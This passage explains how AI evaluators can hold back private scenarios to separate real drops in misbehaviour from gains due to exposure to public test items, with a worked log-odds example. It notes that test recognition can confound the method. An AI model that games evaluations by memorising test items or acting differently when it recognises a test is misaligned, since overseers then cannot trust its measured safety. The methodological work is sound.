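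AI evaluators can rerun an old model as long as its weights remain available, whereas nobody can retest the 14-year-olds of 1999. They can keep some scenarios private and use the same judge to score the old and new models on both the public and private sets. Suppose the misbehaviour rate falls from 40% to 15% on the public set, but only from 38% to 30% on the private one. In log-odds, these are drops of 1.33 and 0.36. About a quarter of the apparent improvement carries over to scenarios that the new model can't have seen, and the rest may come from exposure to the public ones.

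This design assumes the two sets differ only in exposure, so the evaluator should write them together and randomly assign scenarios to each. It doesn't correct for test recognition, because a new model may recognize both sets equally well. It also can't show that an improvement on the private set came from a moderation filter, unless the evaluator can run the model without the filter.
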